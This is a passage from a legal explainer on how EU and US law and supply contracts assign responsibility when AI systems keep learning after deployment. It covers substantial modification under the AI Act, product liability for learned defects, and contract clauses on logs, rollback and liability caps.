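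Under an exception in *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed them at the time. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43, and the European Commission's page doesn't yet show the new wording. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendments into account, still describes this exception.

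The Act therefore permits continuous learning within limits set in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices. For most listed uses, including insurance, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. The software company would both set the limits on its tool's learning and judge whether they were adequate.

It is not settled how precise those limits must be. The company might write that the tool "adapts to local applicants", which would allow almost anything. Or it might write that learning can change any applicant's risk score by at most 5% and the gap between two districts' average scores by at most 2%, which an authority could test. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment means fewer new ones later. The paper is part of a think tank's series,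 which received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

Schnurr tries out the definition on a retailer's hiring tool, which its vendor had assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Change | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing current staff for promotion, with new kinds of data and video analysis | Retailer | Probably |
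| Using the tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Unclear |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Unclear, since results may shift between demographic groups |
| Adjusting the scoring and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings | Retailer | Unclear, since risks may change although the code and training data don't |
| Replacing the underlying model with a newer version | Vendor | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

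The routine cases are the unclear ones. The EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines in June 2026, and Schnurr wants it to publish criteria and lists of examples.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a stricter reading for medicine, in which retraining is substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. In its worked example, the developer of a general-purpose model retrains it, and a triage tool built on the model starts to rank patients differently. The tool's provider must then retest the tool and return to the last validated version until the reassessment is complete, which is possible only if the provider can still get the old model.

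One system's output can also be another system's input. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to warn nurses when a patient on the ward is getting worse. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from the first one's score. The first provider recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though it hasn't been changed. Article 26(4) arguably requires the hospital to check that the new scores still suit the ward system, since the hospital controls the connection between the two systems.

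For the insurance tool, the exception would cover only learning that stayed within the limits. If the gap between districts grew beyond those limits, the change would probably be a substantial modification, because the high-risk requirements include measures against bias. The Act is less clear about who would have made that modification.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank would make such a change of purpose if it used its general assistant to score loan applicants. The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system.

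Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must still supply adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing where relevant. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank should check the supplier's terms for this restriction before putting its assistant to a new use.

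Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of the model inside it, covering the information and access the provider needs. The software company would need such an agreement with the developer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that a provider may have no practical way to compel a model developer outside the EU to supply the documentation, and recommends making it a condition of purchase.

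Whether ordinary use could turn the agent's firm into the provider depends on what it means to "make" a substantial modification. The agent's choices caused the change, but the software company built the learning process and the agent used the tool as instructed, so the better reading is that the company made the modification. Otherwise the Act would shift a provider's duties from the company that can test a model to a firm that can't. The answer might be different if the agent had switched off a limit or added data that the instructions forbade.

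The parties probably can't avoid the question by contract. Article 25 expressly allows them to allocate the obligations differently when a customer puts its name on a system, but has no such wording for a substantial modification or a change of purpose. They can still agree who will reimburse whom.

A different test applies to general-purpose models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible after someone fine-tunes one. Non-binding Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

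If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the software company would have to train on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold, because computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Ten million tokens of insurance documents would be 1/500,000 of that. Wilf-Townsend points out that if a model gains abilities through use, the amount of computation before release becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do.

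### The EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates what companies do, but people who are harmed usually need another law to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers software, including AI. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

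Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defence for defects that arise from software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. It also has control over changes it authorises others to make. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, control could last as long as the service. If a hospital runs a downloaded copy, control depends on whether the manufacturer can still supply updates.

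Suppose a heart monitor learns from a hospital's data to sound its alarm later than it did when sold, and a patient dies. If the monitor is defective and still within its maker's control, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the monitor learned the fault after it was sold. The developer of the monitor's model may also be liable if the model was defective and caused the monitor's defect. The hospital would count as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the monitor outside the maker's control and then put it into service.

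Continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. The preamble then treats the product as newly supplied on the day of the change. This restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims and could bring an older system under the new rules.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it doesn't. A developer that can't show which version of the model was in use, or what that version had learned, may therefore find it hard to defend itself. A contract also can't limit what an injured person may claim.

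The Directive would do little for the insurance applicants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. The applicants would have to rely on discrimination law. EU racial equality rules from 2000 prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination in the supply of services, even if it is unintentional. They apply most clearly to the agent's firm and the insurer, because those businesses deal with applicants. Whether applicants could also sue the software company depends more on national law.

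Member states must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules will cover products that reach the market after that date. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a claimant generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company and has to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

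### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of either law. Outside areas such as medical devices, no federal rule determines when a system that has learned in use needs a new assessment. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, had an exception for planned learning much like Europe's, but the deployer set the limits in its own impact assessment. Colorado postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

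In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of that law, the test is whether a product was defective when it was sold or distributed. This test is less suited than the European rule to faults that a product learns later. A claimant could argue that the real defect was a design that let the system learn without adequate limits. In many states, the claimant would then have to show that a safer design was reasonably available.

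Whether AI software is a product is also unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas in its output. Claimants can also sue for negligence, in which case the court would ask whether each party took reasonable care. The developer and the software company might have to explain why they put no limits on learning, and the agent's firm might have to explain why it didn't notice the gap between districts.

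Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would apply to all three parties in the insurance example. Each could still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with others.

State regulators look first to the insurer to answer for discrimination. In December 2023, their national association adopted a model bulletin to remind insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with insurance law, even if the AI comes from a supplier. The supplier's liability is less certain. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. That was an early ruling under employment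 law, but similar reasoning could expose the insurance software company to claims from insurance applicants.

### How contracts divide inputs, learning and losses

Contracts can be more specific than any of these laws about what the customer must supply, which lawyers call a customer dependency. Pinsent Masons' *Disputes risk if service contracts fail to specify AI-related customer dependencies* warns that if a customer promises something as broad as "all necessary data", the supplier can blame the customer for almost any poor result. Matthew Godfrey-Faussett, an expert at the firm, adds that a supplier that insists on perfectly clean data in effect makes the customer bear the risk that the AI performs badly.

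A fairer input specification for the bank's assistant could list the languages, file types and minimum scan quality that the supplier has tested. The bank could promise to update its price list within two working days of a change, and the supplier could promise that the assistant will handle ordinary spelling mistakes and pass unreadable scans to a clerk.

The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) gives two versions of many terms, one favouring the supplier of a ready-made system and the other favouring a customer that has commissioned its own system.

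| Subject | Supplier's version | Customer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to learn | The supplier may use the customer's materials to improve its models | The supplier may use them only as strictly necessary to perform the contract |
| Ownership of what the system learns | Supplier | Customer, which receives it when the contract ends |
| Updates | At the supplier's discretion, without notice | As often as the system reasonably needs, with no loss of performance |
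| Testing | The supplier promises no tests for the customer's own use | Both parties test the system under an agreed schedule |
| Logs | The supplier decides whether the system keeps them | The supplier must record agreed information and give access to it |
| Stopping and rollback | The supplier may stop the system without paying compensation | The supplier must stop it on request and, if agreed, keep and restore earlier versions |
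| Discrimination | The supplier has taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk | The system will not cause unlawful discrimination |

Under the supplier's version, the supplier owns everything the system learns, but the customer is "wholly responsible" for the system's continued operation and maintenance after installation. A customer that accepts both terms could have to deal with faults in something it doesn't own and may not be able to inspect.

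The customer's version may promise too much, because few suppliers could guarantee that an update will never reduce performance. A more realistic clause would require, say, 30 days' notice of an update, access to both the old and new models during that time, and a limit on the number of answers that go from right to wrong in the bank's own tests. The Society for Computers & Law also says that the usual acceptance test on delivery is unlikely to suit AI, which needs monitoring and testing throughout its use.

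Its rollback clause would require the supplier to keep a log of the main differences between versions. For a system that learns, the clause should also cover adapters and memory. The parties have to agree who pays to store old versions. A supplier that leaves after installing the system may be unable to restore them.

If the supplier fails to keep the agreed records, an optional clause lets the customer ask the court to presume the fact that those records would have proved, unless the supplier shows otherwise. The customer must still prove that the breach caused its loss. For the insurance tool, useful records would include each version's scores by district, the data it learned from and any changes an agent made to its settings. They could show whether the gap appeared because of the company's learning rule or because the agent ignored the instructions.

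The discrimination clause could also decide who ultimately pays for the applicants' claims. Under the customer's version, the agent's firm could seek its losses from the software company even though the firm's own use had caused the change, unless another term excluded changes that customers cause. Under the supplier's version, the software company could argue that it had taken reasonable steps, such as random checks in both districts.

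Most suppliers also cap the total they will pay. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* reports that suppliers may argue that their normal cap should apply because AI is just another part of their technology. Luke Scanlon of the firm replies that an AI failure can affect every transaction instead of one and may be harder to detect, which can justify a higher cap. Customers increasingly win a separate, higher "super-cap", or no cap, for breaches of a ban on using their data to train general models.

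Suppose the bank pays £200,000 a year for its assistant, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The assistant learns a false rule, and the bank has to review a year's 50,000 drafts at £8 each, for a total of £400,000. Even if the supplier is wholly at fault, the bank would still bear half the cost. A super-cap of £1 million would cover the whole review, but only if the contract applied it to harmful learning as well as to misuse of data.

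A higher liability cap can expose a company that sits between the developer and the customer. Scanlon notes that developers of the most advanced models often disclaim liability for the accuracy of outputs, and suppliers may pass those terms on to their customers. If the insurance software company promised the agent's firm more than the developer had promised the software company, the software company would have to cover the difference. Scanlon advises customers to ask for the developer's terms before they sign. If the supplier can't offer adequate protection, it may have to take on the risk and account for it in its price, or the customer will need its own controls.
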